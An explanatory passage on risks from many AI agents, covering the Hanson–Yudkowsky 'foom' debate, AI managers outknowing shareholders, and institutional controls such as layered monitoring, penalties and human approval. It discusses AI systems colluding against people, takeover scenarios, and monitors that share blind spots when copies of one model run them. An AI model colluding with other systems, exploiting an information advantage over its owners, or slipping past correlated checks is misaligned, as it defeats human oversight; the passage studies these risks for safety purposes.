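Even if copies of an AI cooperated perfectly, they might not serve their owners. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that the principal-agent problem between shareholders and AI managers will get worse, because the managers will know everything about the firm while the shareholders will know no more than they do today.

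### Would one project pull ahead of everyone else?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. People call this the AI-Foom debate, after "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion in ability.

Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, which different groups make and others buy, copy or adapt. He pointed to the change to farming, after which the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years, and the change to industry, after which it doubled about every 15. Neither change, though enormous, allowed one village or factory to take over the world. A project that tried to invent everything alone would miss the benefits of trade and fall behind. Hanson therefore expected AI to speed up growth across a whole economy, with many competitors advancing together.

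Yudkowsky replied that no farm or factory could ever redesign its own intelligence. An AI that could do so would use each improvement to find the next. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily use each other's skills, and this difficulty would slow the spread of progress. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brain gave people a huge advantage over chimpanzees, who could not buy or copy it.

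Much of the dispute is about whether progress would spread faster as it accelerated. Suppose rivals always reach the leader's current level three months later. The leader is then about 19% more capable than its rivals if ability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

Developments since 2008 give each side some support. Several companies have models of roughly similar ability, and they can learn from each other's published research and from the text that rival models produce, as Hanson would have expected. But single models have learned law, programming and chemistry together, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general-purpose mind than a market in separately developed skills. AI already helps with AI research, though Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

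Even if several organisations kept pace with each other, this might not protect people. Rivals with similar systems could watch for an attack, repair weaknesses and resist a takeover. But Karnofsky argued that a balance of power between AI systems wouldn't help if their aims differed from people's and they were willing to work together against people. Systems with different owners and instructions would have to cooperate, though, and even copies of one model don't do so reliably.

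Rivalry also has dangers. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a rival's monitoring system might miss the same warning sign. A company that fears falling behind also has a reason to remove the human checks that slow it down.

### Governing agents through institutions

Societies don't rely on everyone being good. They also have contracts, police, courts and accountants, and some researchers propose similar institutions for AI agents.

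Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, worry that safety research mostly deals with one powerful system at a time. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but they could pass each task to whichever of them was best at it. Developers who tested only individual agents might not notice that AGI had appeared. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whether groups of agents regularly solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.

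One proposal has four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check the agents' output before it affected the real world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that without deliberate design, agents will take part in the existing human economy rather than a separate one.

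Several layers of checks help most if they fail for different reasons. If copies of one model ran all the checks, they would tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes how such rules could work in practice. A public manifest states the rules in a precise form that agents can read and verify. A separate system tracks each agent's status and past violations, and a controller penalises agents that break the rules, so the rules don't depend on the agents' own preferences.

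Penalties may deter AI agents less than they deter people. A fine deters an employee who wants to keep her money, but an agent may have nothing it would act to keep, and punishing one copy of an agent won't deter other copies that have no record of it. Whoever controls an agent can still stop it by withdrawing its permissions or computing power, but this protects people only if the agent can't obtain either one elsewhere.

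The hardest choice is how much to slow agents down. If people have to approve everything that agents do in the outside world, an AI organisation loses much of its advantage in speed, and its owners will be tempted to use one with fewer checks. Automatic checks could keep up, as the exchange's five-second pause did in 2010, but its engineers knew in advance to look for a sudden fall in prices. Nobody can describe so precisely every way an organisation of AI agents might go wrong.
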